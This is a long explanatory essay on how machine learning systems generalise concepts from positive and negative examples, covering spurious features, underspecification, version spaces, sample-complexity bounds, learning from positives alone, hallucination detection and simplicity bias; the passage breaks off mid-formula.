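# How machine learning systems generalise a concept learned from positive and negative examples

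## What it means to learn a concept from examples and non-examples

In machine learning, concept learning is the task of inferring a general rule from cases that fall under it and cases that do not. A spam filter learns this way from emails that people have marked as junk or as wanted, and an image classifier learns "bird" from photographs with and without birds. Psychologists study the same ability in people. In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin described their experiments on how people form categories. The learner, whether a person or a machine, sees a finite number of examples and has to classify cases it has not seen. Usually more than one rule fits the examples, so the learner may infer a different rule from the one its teacher intended.

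### The basic terms

A concept is a rule that sorts every possible input into those that fall under it and those that do not. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook on machine learning, describes a concept equivalently as a subset of a larger set (the birds among the animals) or as a function that returns true for members of the subset and false for everything else. If X is the set of all possible inputs, the target concept is a function c from X to {0, 1}.

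A positive example is a training input x with the label c(x) = 1, and a negative example is one with the label c(x) = 0. A feature is any property of the input that a rule can use, such as a colour, a beak, or a faint pattern spread over many pixels. A hypothesis h is a candidate rule and, like c, is a function from X to {0, 1}. The learner tries to find an h that agrees with c on all of X, but it can compare h with c only on the training examples.

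Generalisation is going from the training examples to the rest of X. It rests on the assumption that a rule that approximates the target well over a large enough set of training examples will also approximate it well over unseen examples. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* calls this the inductive learning hypothesis. How safe the assumption is depends on where the unseen examples come from.

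The training distribution is the range of inputs that can appear in the training data and how often each kind appears. The test distribution is the same thing for the inputs used to test the learned rule. Developers usually split one dataset at random into a training set and a held-out test set, so the two distributions are identical. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a test set "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), the standard statistical term. A score on it measures generalisation within the training distribution. If the test inputs come from a different range or mix, such as X-rays from a new hospital, they are out of distribution, and the score measures generalisation beyond the training distribution.

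### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose every positive example is a red square and every negative example is a blue circle. Size varies in both groups, so it gives nothing away. The rule "red" fits all of the examples. So does "square", and so does "red and square". ("Red or square" fits too, as do stranger rules, but three are enough to show the problem.)

| Input | In the training data? | "Red" | "Square" | "Red and square" |
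|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | yes | positive | positive | positive |
| Blue circle | yes | negative | negative | negative |
| Red circle | no | positive | negative | negative |
| Blue square | no | negative | positive | negative |

The rules part company only on red circles and blue squares, and the training data contain neither.

If the teacher meant "square", shape is a core feature, a property that makes something an instance of the intended concept. Colour is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of the intended concept. If the teacher had meant "red", colour would be core and shape spurious, and if the teacher had meant "red and square", both would be core, even with the same training examples. Whether a feature is core or spurious therefore depends on what the teacher meant, not on the data. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge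 this when they describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder".

Definitions for real images are similar but messier. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) calls a feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, such as a dog's limbs, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. It also gives a more formal definition, but warns that even this is incomplete because other confounding factors may be at work. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses "spurious" more narrowly. A bird feeder that often appears in photographs of hummingbirds is only a correlated feature until a classifier picks it up, at which point it becomes spurious. The feeder becomes harmful if it alone makes the classifier output "hummingbird" when no bird is present. The broader usage, in which colour is spurious in the example above whatever the learner does with it, has the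 advantage of separating facts about the data from facts about the trained model.

Colour in this example is completely correlated with the label, meaning that the two go together in every training example. The correlation would be incomplete if 5 in every 100 squares were blue and 5 in every 100 circles were red. The rule "red" would then get 5% of the training examples wrong and the rule "square" would get none wrong, so the data would favour the intended rule at least slightly. When the correlation is complete, the training examples provide no such evidence, and training methods for that case need evidence from another source.

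Even when the correlation is incomplete, though, the training data can reward the wrong rule over the intended one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The doctor who drew the mark may have known things that the photograph does not show. A classifier must therefore use the ink to get the best possible score on such data, even though the ink will be missing when the classifier helps make the diagnosis.

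The red squares pose a different problem, underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs. D'Amour and colleagues define it for a whole training procedure, which is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same held-out performance. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. The number of infections at first grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with five infectious days gives 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.4 with ten. In their simulation, two pairs of values that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

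### Why a perfect held-out score does not help

Testing on fresh data from the same source would not reveal that a learner had settled on colour. The accuracies of two rules on a distribution can differ by at most the probability of drawing an input on which the rules disagree. For "red", "square" and "red and square", that probability is zero, because the source never produces a red circle or a blue square. All three rules therefore get every held-out example right, however many there are.

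Rare exceptions help only a little. If one shape in a hundred were a red circle or a blue square, a held-out set of 100 shapes would contain none of them about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Even on a much larger set, the accuracy of a model that learned "red" would differ from that of a model that learned "square" by only about one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary error.

A label on one of the missing combinations can separate the rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) gives the example of cows that always stand on grass and camels that always stand on sand, where a classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds both score perfectly. The label of a single picture of a cow in the desert decides between the two. Deciding among the three rules above can take two labels. If a red circle is positive, the rule is "red"; if it is negative, choosing between the other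 two rules also requires the label of a blue square.

Geirhos and colleagues tested a small version of this by training a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger, so at least three rules would separate the two categories, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels. The network, which had three fully connected layers, did very well on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers removed the link between position and category, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned to classify by position.

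The same thing happens outside toy problems. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that one can substitute for another, and each model used a different selection of these substitutes. The models scored about equally well on held-out British participants. Their scores varied far more on "non-British" participants, and a model's rank in the first group only weakly predicted its rank in the second (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement).

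### The tank detector that learned the weather

The best-known illustration of this is a story about the US Army. In the version that opens Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, then train the network on half of each. It classifies the other half without error, but does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The network has learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because the tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the empty forest photographs on sunny days.

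This is probably a legend. The essayist Gwern Branwen collected dozens of retellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no primary source for any of them. The details also vary. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, the decade is anything from the 1960s to the 1990s, and the giveaway is clouds, shadows, the time of day or a badly developed roll of film. The oldest printed version in the collection is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, where Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) already call it a legend and cite no source. In their version, the photos with tanks are the sunny ones. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a book the same year, but left out the word "legend".

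The tank story may be partly true. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes a system for detecting complex targets in aerial photographs. But Kanal recalled in 1991 that the tank project had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which is more or less the opposite of the story. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin claims the story as his own in an email that appears in a LessWrong thread, *machine learning and unintended consequences*. He writes that about fifty years earlier he heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks, and that he stood up and suggested it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He reports no test that confirmed this. Branwen guesses that the talk concerned Kanal and Randall's work and that later tellers turned Fredkin's suggestion into a finding. This is plausible,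 but Fredkin names neither the speaker nor the year.

The same thing has happened in better-documented cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others. Branwen still thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger, and cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros in which a "car" detector dropped from 57% to 36% when they moved it from one image collection to another. That is a serious loss but far from total failure, so the detector had learned something about cars.

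### Embeddings, linear classifiers and three scores

A neural network turns its input, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called the input's embedding. Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of entries, but a toy one for the coloured shapes could have three, for redness, squareness and size, so a small red square would be (1, 1, 0.3).

A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. The final step of an image classifier is typically linear too. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), for example, each class score is a linear function of the values in the network's second-to-last layer. On the toy embedding, weights of (1, 0, 0) with a constant of −0.5 give the rule "red", (0, 1, 0) with −0.5 gives "square", and (1, 1, 0) with −1.5 gives "red and square". All three rules fit the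 training data, even though the embedding records colour and shape perfectly.

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right. It is an average, so a large group of easy inputs can hide a small group on which the classifier fails.

Worst-group accuracy addresses this by splitting the test set into groups and reporting the lowest group accuracy. In the earlier example of an incomplete correlation, where 5% of squares are blue and 5% of circles are red, the rule "red" has 95% accuracy but 0% worst-group accuracy, because it gets every blue square and every red circle wrong. The evaluator has to know which groups to check, and the test set has to contain them.

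AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to classifiers that output a score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every negative scores higher than every positive. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the concept is "square", a classifier that scores shapes by redness gets an AUROC of 1 when the squares are red and the circles are blue, and 0 when the colours are swapped.

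### What fixes the outcome

The rule a learner ends up with depends first on the examples people choose to show it. One labelled blue square can show whether the concept is "red" or "square", which a million more red squares cannot do. Where the examples fit more than one rule, the result depends on the learner's biases. Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out in 1992 that networks with different starting weights or training procedures can agree on all the training cases and still differ completely on new inputs. Architecture also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have used position to tell the stars from the moons. The training objective has an effect too, because the usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple feature that works, even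 if other features are available. Finally, if developers choose between models only by their held-out scores, and those scores are equal, they are in effect choosing at random between "red" and "square".

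## What positive and negative examples can settle

Some labelled examples settle far more than others. If a learner knows that a red square is positive and then learns that a blue square is negative, the colour must be responsible, because nothing else has changed. A negative blue circle is less informative, since either the colour or the shape could explain the label. Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, describes a learning program built around this difference.

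### Near misses

Winston's program learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. *A Blocks World Learning Example*, a short teaching note, explains that the program starts with the description of one known arch as its definition, widens the definition to include other arches, and narrows it to exclude near misses. A near miss is a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single relevant respect.

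Suppose a program is learning what an arch is, and its first example is two upright bricks with a third brick lying across them. A second arch has a wedge on top, so the program drops the requirement that the top piece be a brick. Then the teacher pushes the uprights together and labels the result "not an arch". The only change is the missing gap, so the program adds the condition that the uprights must not touch. If the teacher had also laid the top piece on the ground, the program could not have determined which change mattered.

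Winston's method relied heavily on the teacher. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) point out in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* that the teacher had to label the near misses and understand how the program represented the blocks. The program also kept only one description per concept, so it could not learn an "either/or" concept, and Winston tested it only on toy blocks.

Their own system, ALIGN, finds near misses for itself by retrieving earlier examples that look similar to a new one but have a different label. On 44 sketches of objects such as arches and bridges, including some deliberate lookalikes, ALIGN got 55% right without near misses, and using them improved on that by 7%. On 60 map regions in six categories, such as isthmus and strait, its best accuracy was 77% with near misses and 62% without. That difference is only about nine regions, and each figure is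 the best over a range of settings, but it is in the direction Winston would have expected.

### Counting the rules that remain

*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) described an algorithm that keeps track of every rule consistent with the training data, a set called the version space. Each new example removes the rules that conflict with it. Mitchell discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

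The coloured shapes are simple enough to do this by hand. Each shape is large or small, red or blue, and square or circular. For each of these three attributes, a rule can require one value, require the other, or ignore the attribute, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules, from "anything" to fully specified ones such as "small blue circle". One more rule, "nothing", rejects every shape and brings the total to 28.

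Now the teacher labels a large red square positive. A surviving rule can require "large" or ignore size, require "red" or ignore colour, and require "square" or ignore shape, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules are left. What happens next depends on the choice of negative:

- A large blue square is a near miss. Only rules that require "red" exclude it, and there are 4 of those.
- A small blue circle differs from the positive in all three attributes. Every surviving rule except "anything" already excludes it, so 7 rules are left.

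Two more well-chosen examples after the near miss are enough to isolate "red square":

| Example | Label | Rules it removes | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red square | positive | 20 of the original 28 | 8 |
| Large blue square | negative | the 4 that do not require "red" | 4 |
| Large red circle | negative | "red" and "large red" | 2 |
| Small red square | positive | "large red square" | 1 |

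Near misses, which are negative examples that differ only slightly from positive ones, show which attributes the rule must include. Positive examples that differ from one another show which attributes it can leave out.

The training set from the previous section, red squares against blue circles, cannot narrow the possible rules to one. After a large and a small red square, four rules remain, "anything", "red", "square" and "red square". The first blue circle rules out "anything", but more examples of either kind cannot distinguish between the other three.

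The advantage of near misses grows with the number of attributes. With ten two-valued attributes, 1,024 rules remain after one positive example. A near miss removes 512 of them, while a negative example that differs in all ten attributes removes one. By changing one attribute at a time, a teacher can use 11 examples to identify any of the 59,050 possible rules except the one that rejects every shape.

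A program doesn't need to list that many rules. It can store just the most specific and the most general rules in the version space, since every rule between them also fits the examples. After processing the large red square and the large blue square, for instance, it would store "large red square" and "red".

These results depend on considering only 28 rules. There are eight kinds of shape, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways of sorting them into positive and negative. If the learner allows all 256, each example of a new kind halves the version space, and a near miss eliminates no more rules than a distant negative. After four such examples, 16 rules are left. For each of the four unseen kinds, 8 of these rules classify it as positive and 8 as negative, so the learner has no basis for any prediction. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an AI textbook, points out that the restriction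 to rules that require a combination of values is itself a bias, and that this bias makes prediction possible.

The same restriction can also be wrong. If the teacher means "red or square", a large red circle and a large blue square are both positive, which leaves only "anything" and "large". A large blue circle is negative and removes both, so the version space is empty. A single wrong label can also empty it, which makes the basic method fragile on real data. *Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) extended the method to ambiguous and inconsistent data.

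### How many random examples are enough

Most training data do not come from a teacher who changes one thing at a time. The standard mathematical treatment assumes instead that examples arrive at random from some fixed distribution. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's Razor*, connected the number of examples a learner needs to the number of rules it considers. For a finite set of rules H, it is enough that

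m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of rules, ε is the highest error rate the user will accept, and δ is the highest probability of the guarantee failing that the user will accept. If m is at least this large, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε on new examples from the same distribution.

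To prove the bound, we call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting |H|e^(−εm) equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

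For the 28 rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 10 × (ln 28 + ln 20) is about 63.3, so 64 random examples are enough. The teacher above needed only four to identify the rule exactly. The 64 random examples guarantee only that, with at least 95% probability, any rule that fits them will be right at least 90% of the time. But choosing them requires no knowledge of the concept.

The bound depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so going from 28 rules to the 59,050 for ten attributes raises the number of examples required from 64 to just 140. If every possible way of sorting the inputs is allowed, ten attributes give 1,024 kinds of input and 2^1024 rules, and the bound rises to 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of kinds of input. In 1989, Blumer and colleagues extended the result to infinite sets of rules by replacing ln|H| with a multiple of the VC dimension, the size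 of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.

The guarantee covers only the training distribution. The proof relies on a bad rule being likely to fail on some training example, and this holds only because the rule's error rate on that distribution is above ε. If the teacher means "square" but the training distribution contains only red squares and blue circles, the rule "red" makes no errors there. It therefore isn't bad by the theorem's definition. If the test data contain all four combinations of colour and shape equally often, "red" gets half of them wrong, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

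### A guarantee beyond the training distribution

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) starts with a seemingly harmless difference between training and test images. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image but yellow in the test images. The rule "give the right answer if the pixel is red and the wrong answer if it is yellow" fits the training data perfectly, and the classical bounds give no reason to expect the network to have learned the sensible rule instead.

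The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle in 1946. In one version, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, so the evidence supports "emeralds are grue" just as well as "emeralds are green". Aaronson and colleagues respond by appealing to sparsity, which concerns how few input features a rule depends on. In their model of the puzzle, the inputs are the time and whether the stone is an emerald. The "grue" rule needs both inputs, while the "green" rule needs only whether the stone is an emerald, so a learner restricted to one-feature rules cannot learn "grue".

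Their main theorem turns this into a guarantee. Suppose there are n features, and both the true rule f and the learned rule h depend on at most k of them. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the learner needs about

m ≈ (d + k log n)/ε

examples, where d is the VC dimension of the allowed rules on any k features. The term k log n is the price of not knowing in advance which k features matter. With high probability, any k-sparse rule that fits these examples then has an error rate of at most ε on the training distribution, and also on every test distribution that meets an overlap condition. The condition concerns only the features that f or h uses, of which there are at most 2k. The joint distribution of those features has to be the same in training and testing, while everything else can change completely.

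The proof is mostly the observation that features used by neither rule cannot affect whether the two rules agree. If neither f nor h uses the top-left pixel, for example, its colour makes no difference. The condition has to cover the features h uses as well as those f uses, because a rule like the perverse one above uses the pixel and fails when it changes.

A second version of the theorem allows the mix of relevant features to differ between training and testing, as long as nothing common in the test data was too rare in training. Suppose 1% of the training shapes are exceptions, split equally between red circles and blue squares, and the test data contain all four combinations equally often. Red circles make up 0.5% of the training data and 25% of the test data, a ratio of 0.02. A rule with a 10% error rate in testing must then have an error rate of at least 0.2% in training. Replacing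 0.1 with 0.002 in the bound for the 28 rules raises the number of examples required from 64 to 3,164, of which about 32 would be exceptions.

When there are no exceptions, the ratio is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Size can change by any amount between training and testing, because neither "red" nor "square" depends on it. But if the teacher means "square" and the learner picks "red", the condition applies to colour and shape jointly, and the training data lack two of the four combinations. Preferring sparse rules doesn't favour the intended rule either, since "red" and "square" each use one feature.

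The theorem covers any sparse rule that fits but gives no algorithm for finding one, which Aaronson and colleagues list as an open problem. A user also cannot check the overlap condition directly without knowing which features the true rule uses. The answer to Goodman also depends on the choice of features. If one of the inputs were "emerald before 2030 or sapphire after", then "grue" would be the one-feature rule and "green" would need two. Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, so it still holds if the coordinates are rotated, but this does not cover Goodman's redefinition, which is not a rotation.

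Aaronson and colleagues also trained a linear model on census data from Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on Texans. They varied how many of 711 input columns the model could use. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% with about 102 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 702. Accuracy on held-out Californians was about 87.6% in both cases, so testing on them would not have revealed the drop. This result fits the theory but does not test the theorem, because the researchers compared the columns between the two states one at a time, and the theorem's condition is about the columns' joint distribution.

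### Learning from positives alone

Everything so far has relied on negative examples. E. Mark Gold studied learning without them in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). In this field, a "language" is any set of strings, so it plays the role of a concept. An adversary picks a language from a known list and presents its members one by one, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually present every member. The learner guesses a language after each example. It identifies the language in the limit if, after finitely many examples, its guess is right and never changes.

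No positive example can refute a guess that is too broad. If the target is "birds" and the learner guesses "animals", every positive example fits the guess, because every bird is an animal.

A learner might try to avoid this by always guessing the narrowest language that fits. That works for the 28 rules about shapes, because large and small red squares together make "red square" the narrowest rule that fits. It fails on some longer lists of possible targets, such as {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, along with the set of all positive whole numbers. The narrowest guess is always a finite set, so the learner never identifies the infinite one.

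No other strategy does better on this list. The adversary can repeat 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then repeat 2 until it guesses {1, 2}, then repeat 3, and so on. The learner has to make each guess eventually, because the numbers it has seen so far might be the whole set. But if the adversary keeps adding numbers this way, it presents every whole number, and the learner never stops changing its guess.

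In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of languages a learner can identify from positive examples. Each language on the list needs a tell-tale, which is a finite set of its members such that no other language on the list both contains the tell-tale and lies entirely within the first language. If the list contains the set of all whole numbers and every finite set of them, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite selection from it also fits inside one of the finite sets. If the list consists of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, each language's smallest member is a tell-tale, so the learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen.

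Labelled negatives remove the problem. Suppose the adversary has to go through every possible string and label it as in or out of the language. The learner guesses the first language on its list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language before the target disagrees with the target about some string, and that string turns up after a finite time. Only finitely many languages come before the target, so the learner eventually reaches it and stays there. This works for any list, even an infinite one, as long as the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given language.

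### Detecting hallucinations

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) applied this framework to false statements by language models. They treat the set of all true statements as the unknown language K and the set of everything a model can output as G. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. A detector sees true statements one by one, can check whether the model would output a given statement, and must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether the model hallucinates.

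Let K be the set of true statements and G the set of statements a language model can produce. There is a proof that a detector shown only true statements can tell whether G contains a false one exactly when a learner could identify K from positive examples alone, which is rarely possible. One direction of the proof is straightforward, because a learner that has identified K can go through all possible statements and look for one that is in G but not in K.

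Conversely, a working detector can be used to identify K by running a copy of it on each candidate language as if that language were a model's output. Any candidate that lacks some true statement drops out when that statement appears among the examples. Positive examples can't rule out a candidate that contains all of K and something more, but such a candidate contains a falsehood, so the detector eventually flags it as hallucinating. Eventually, the first candidate on the list that survives both tests is K.

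(Karbasi and colleagues offer the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on as a case in which detection is impossible. This looks like a slip, since each of those languages has a tell-tale.)

Hallucination detection is always possible in the limit if the examples include false statements labelled as false. The detector flags the model as hallucinating as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model would output. If the model can output a false statement, that statement eventually appears among the examples.

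The theorem guarantees success only in the limit, and it puts no bound on how many labels the detector needs or how much computation it uses. A verdict of "no hallucinations so far" is never final, because the next labelled falsehood might be one the model would output. The theorem also assumes that someone will eventually label every possible statement correctly. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples and how much computation detection needs, and how noisy labels affect it. They present the result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. That reading seems too generous to me, but a narrower conclusion does hold, which is that true statements alone are usually not enough to learn which statements are false.

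Producing new members of a language is much easier than identifying it. Karbasi and colleagues cite a theorem by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) that, for any countable list of infinite languages, a learner given only positive examples of the target language can reach a point after which everything it produces is a valid member it has not seen. A system can therefore produce correct new examples of a concept indefinitely without ever determining the concept's boundaries.

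### When positives favour narrower rules

Gold's adversary can present examples in the least helpful order. People usually assume that examples are chosen more helpfully. If someone teaches you a word by pointing at three Dalmatians, you will probably conclude that it means "Dalmatian" and not "dog". Both meanings fit, but three random dogs would be unlikely to all be Dalmatians.

Suppose each positive example is drawn at random from the concept, with every member equally likely. If the concept has |h| members, each has probability 1/|h| of being drawn, so a particular sequence of n examples has probability (1/|h|)^n. When two concepts both fit the examples, the one with fewer members therefore gets more support, and its advantage grows exponentially with n. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths called this the size principle in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001).

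This happens quickly with the shapes. After three positives, all red squares but not all the same size, four rules fit: "anything" covers 8 kinds of shape, "red" and "square" cover 4 each, and "red square" covers 2. Under these rules, the probabilities of the three examples are 1/512, 1/64, 1/64 and 1/8, respectively. If the four rules were equally likely beforehand, "red square" now has a probability of 64/81, or 79%. After five such examples, it has a probability of 94%. "Red square" becomes the most probable rule without any negative examples, although the broader rules are still possible.

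This depends on how the examples arose. If the teacher instead picks shapes at random from all those available and then labels them, the choice of shapes carries no information about the concept, and all four rules fit the labels equally well. Random sampling alone isn't enough either, because the size principle also assumes that the learner knows how likely each member is to appear. Karbasi and colleagues note that their impossibility result carries over to randomly generated examples in a setting where the learner doesn't know this.

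When that assumption is wrong, more data make the learner more confident in the wrong concept. If the teacher means "square" but owns only red ones, then after ten examples the learner assigns 99.8% probability to "red square" and will reject the first blue square it is shown. An ordinary classifier, which learns only to predict labels from inputs, does not apply the size principle, so something else must determine which of the rules that fit the examples it chooses.

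## Which of the fitting rules a neural network learns

The training process determines which of the fitting rules an ordinary neural network learns. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from small weights and repeatedly changes each one a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent changes a weight more when changing it reduces the loss faster, so features that are easy to extract gain influence first. Once these features have made the loss small, the gradient is also small, and the other features are strengthened little.

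### Two features and one loss

A model with two inputs is enough to show this. Let y be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let a be +1 for red shapes and −1 for blue ones. The model receives shape as c·y and colour as s·a, where c and s are the strengths of the two features. It computes the score

f = u·c·y + v·s·a,

where the weights u and v both start at zero and a positive score means "square". Shape is the core feature and colour is spurious. The margin m = y·f is positive when the model is right, and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), shrinks as the margin grows.

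If every square is red and every circle is blue, then a = y and m = cu + sv. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

du/dt = c/(1 + e^m) and dv/dt = s/(1 + e^m),

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. It starts at one half and falls towards zero for both weights, whichever feature raised the margin.

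The weights for colour and shape grow in the ratio c : s, where c and s are the strengths of the two features, so their contributions to the score are in the ratio c² : s². If colour is three times as strong as shape (c = 3, s = 1), it supplies 90% of the score. On a blue square, where the two features conflict, colour outweighs shape and the model answers "circle". More training does not help, because the ratio stays the same.

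Solving the equations gives m + e^m = 1 + (c² + s²)t. The probability of the wrong label drops to 1% at about t = 10.3, when the margin m is 4.6. Shape has contributed only 0.46 to that margin. If the model had no colour input, shape would have contributed 2.2 by then.

Exceptions eventually correct the model, but slowly. If 5% of the shapes have the "wrong" colour, a numerical solution with the same strengths gets every exception wrong until about t = 23, but gets the typical shapes right from the first step. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the spurious weight to grow faster than the core one initially. If a share λ of the examples are exceptions, this happens when s(1 − 2λ) > c. In a test on synthetic data, a linear model's behaviour changed where the condition predicted.

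Extra layers make the competition between features more uneven. In a network with two linear layers, a feature's influence depends on a product of weights, so the influence grows roughly in proportion to its current size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) restates a classical result that when gradient descent starts from small weights, such a network learns the components of a problem one at a time, strongest first. Suppose two features start with an influence of 0.01 and grow exponentially at rates of 3 and 1. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only about 0.05.

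### Simplicity bias

Researchers call the tendency to learn simple functions "simplicity bias", and many first used it to explain why networks generalise well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) argued that it also explains some failures. The paper defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is high for positives and low for negatives, and four if positives and negatives alternate in five bands.

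One of Shah and colleagues' datasets had 50 features, a simple one of the first kind and 49 of the second, and each was enough to predict the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled feature values between examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the score (the area under the precision–recall curve) to 0.5, no better than guessing, while shuffling the other 49 together left it at 1.0. Networks also used only the digit when trained on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, where a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck.

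The bias persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In another dataset, noise limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy while the complex features still allowed perfect accuracy, yet the networks relied on the simple feature alone. These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same pitfalls hold more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later rigorously defined the bias for networks with one hidden layer and showed that these networks have it.

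Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add that the amount of data matters. They treat learning as compression, in which the learner minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and the labels it gets wrong. Suppose "red" takes 10 bits to describe, "square" takes 100, and 5% of the examples are exceptions to "red". Encoding the labels then takes about 0.29 bits per example under "red" and none under "square", so "square" gives the shorter total description from 315 examples onwards. If "red" had no exceptions, it would always give the shorter description. Kasetty and colleagues report that networks trained on a semi-synthetic benchmark switched features in the order this account predicts. The account also allows for cases in which less data is safer because the complex feature is the unreliable one.

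The best-known example in natural images is the choice between texture and shape. Experiments from 2018 onwards found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify objects mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. But texture isn't obviously "simpler" than shape in the sense of needing fewer straight pieces.

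### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), which cites the texture experiments, replaces simplicity with a broader idea. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). It defines a shortcut as a feature that is more available but less predictive than the core feature.

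To vary predictivity and availability separately, they generated each example from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number comes from a bell curve centred above zero for positives and equally far below zero for negatives. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its number's sign matches the label. They fixed this at 90% for the core feature and varied it for the shortcut. They then multiplied each number by an amplification factor, which sets the feature's availability, and added it to a 100-dimensional input along its own random direction. In some experiments they also made a feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers, which the model had to undo.

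Even an ideal classifier would use both features. With an 85% shortcut and the correlation that Hermann and colleagues chose, it puts about two and a half times as much weight on the core feature as on the shortcut. Their measure therefore compares a model with the ideal. They test the model on a grid of 900 inputs that covers all combinations of the two numbers, and calculate

reliance = |average of p × sign(shortcut)| − |average of p × sign(core)|,

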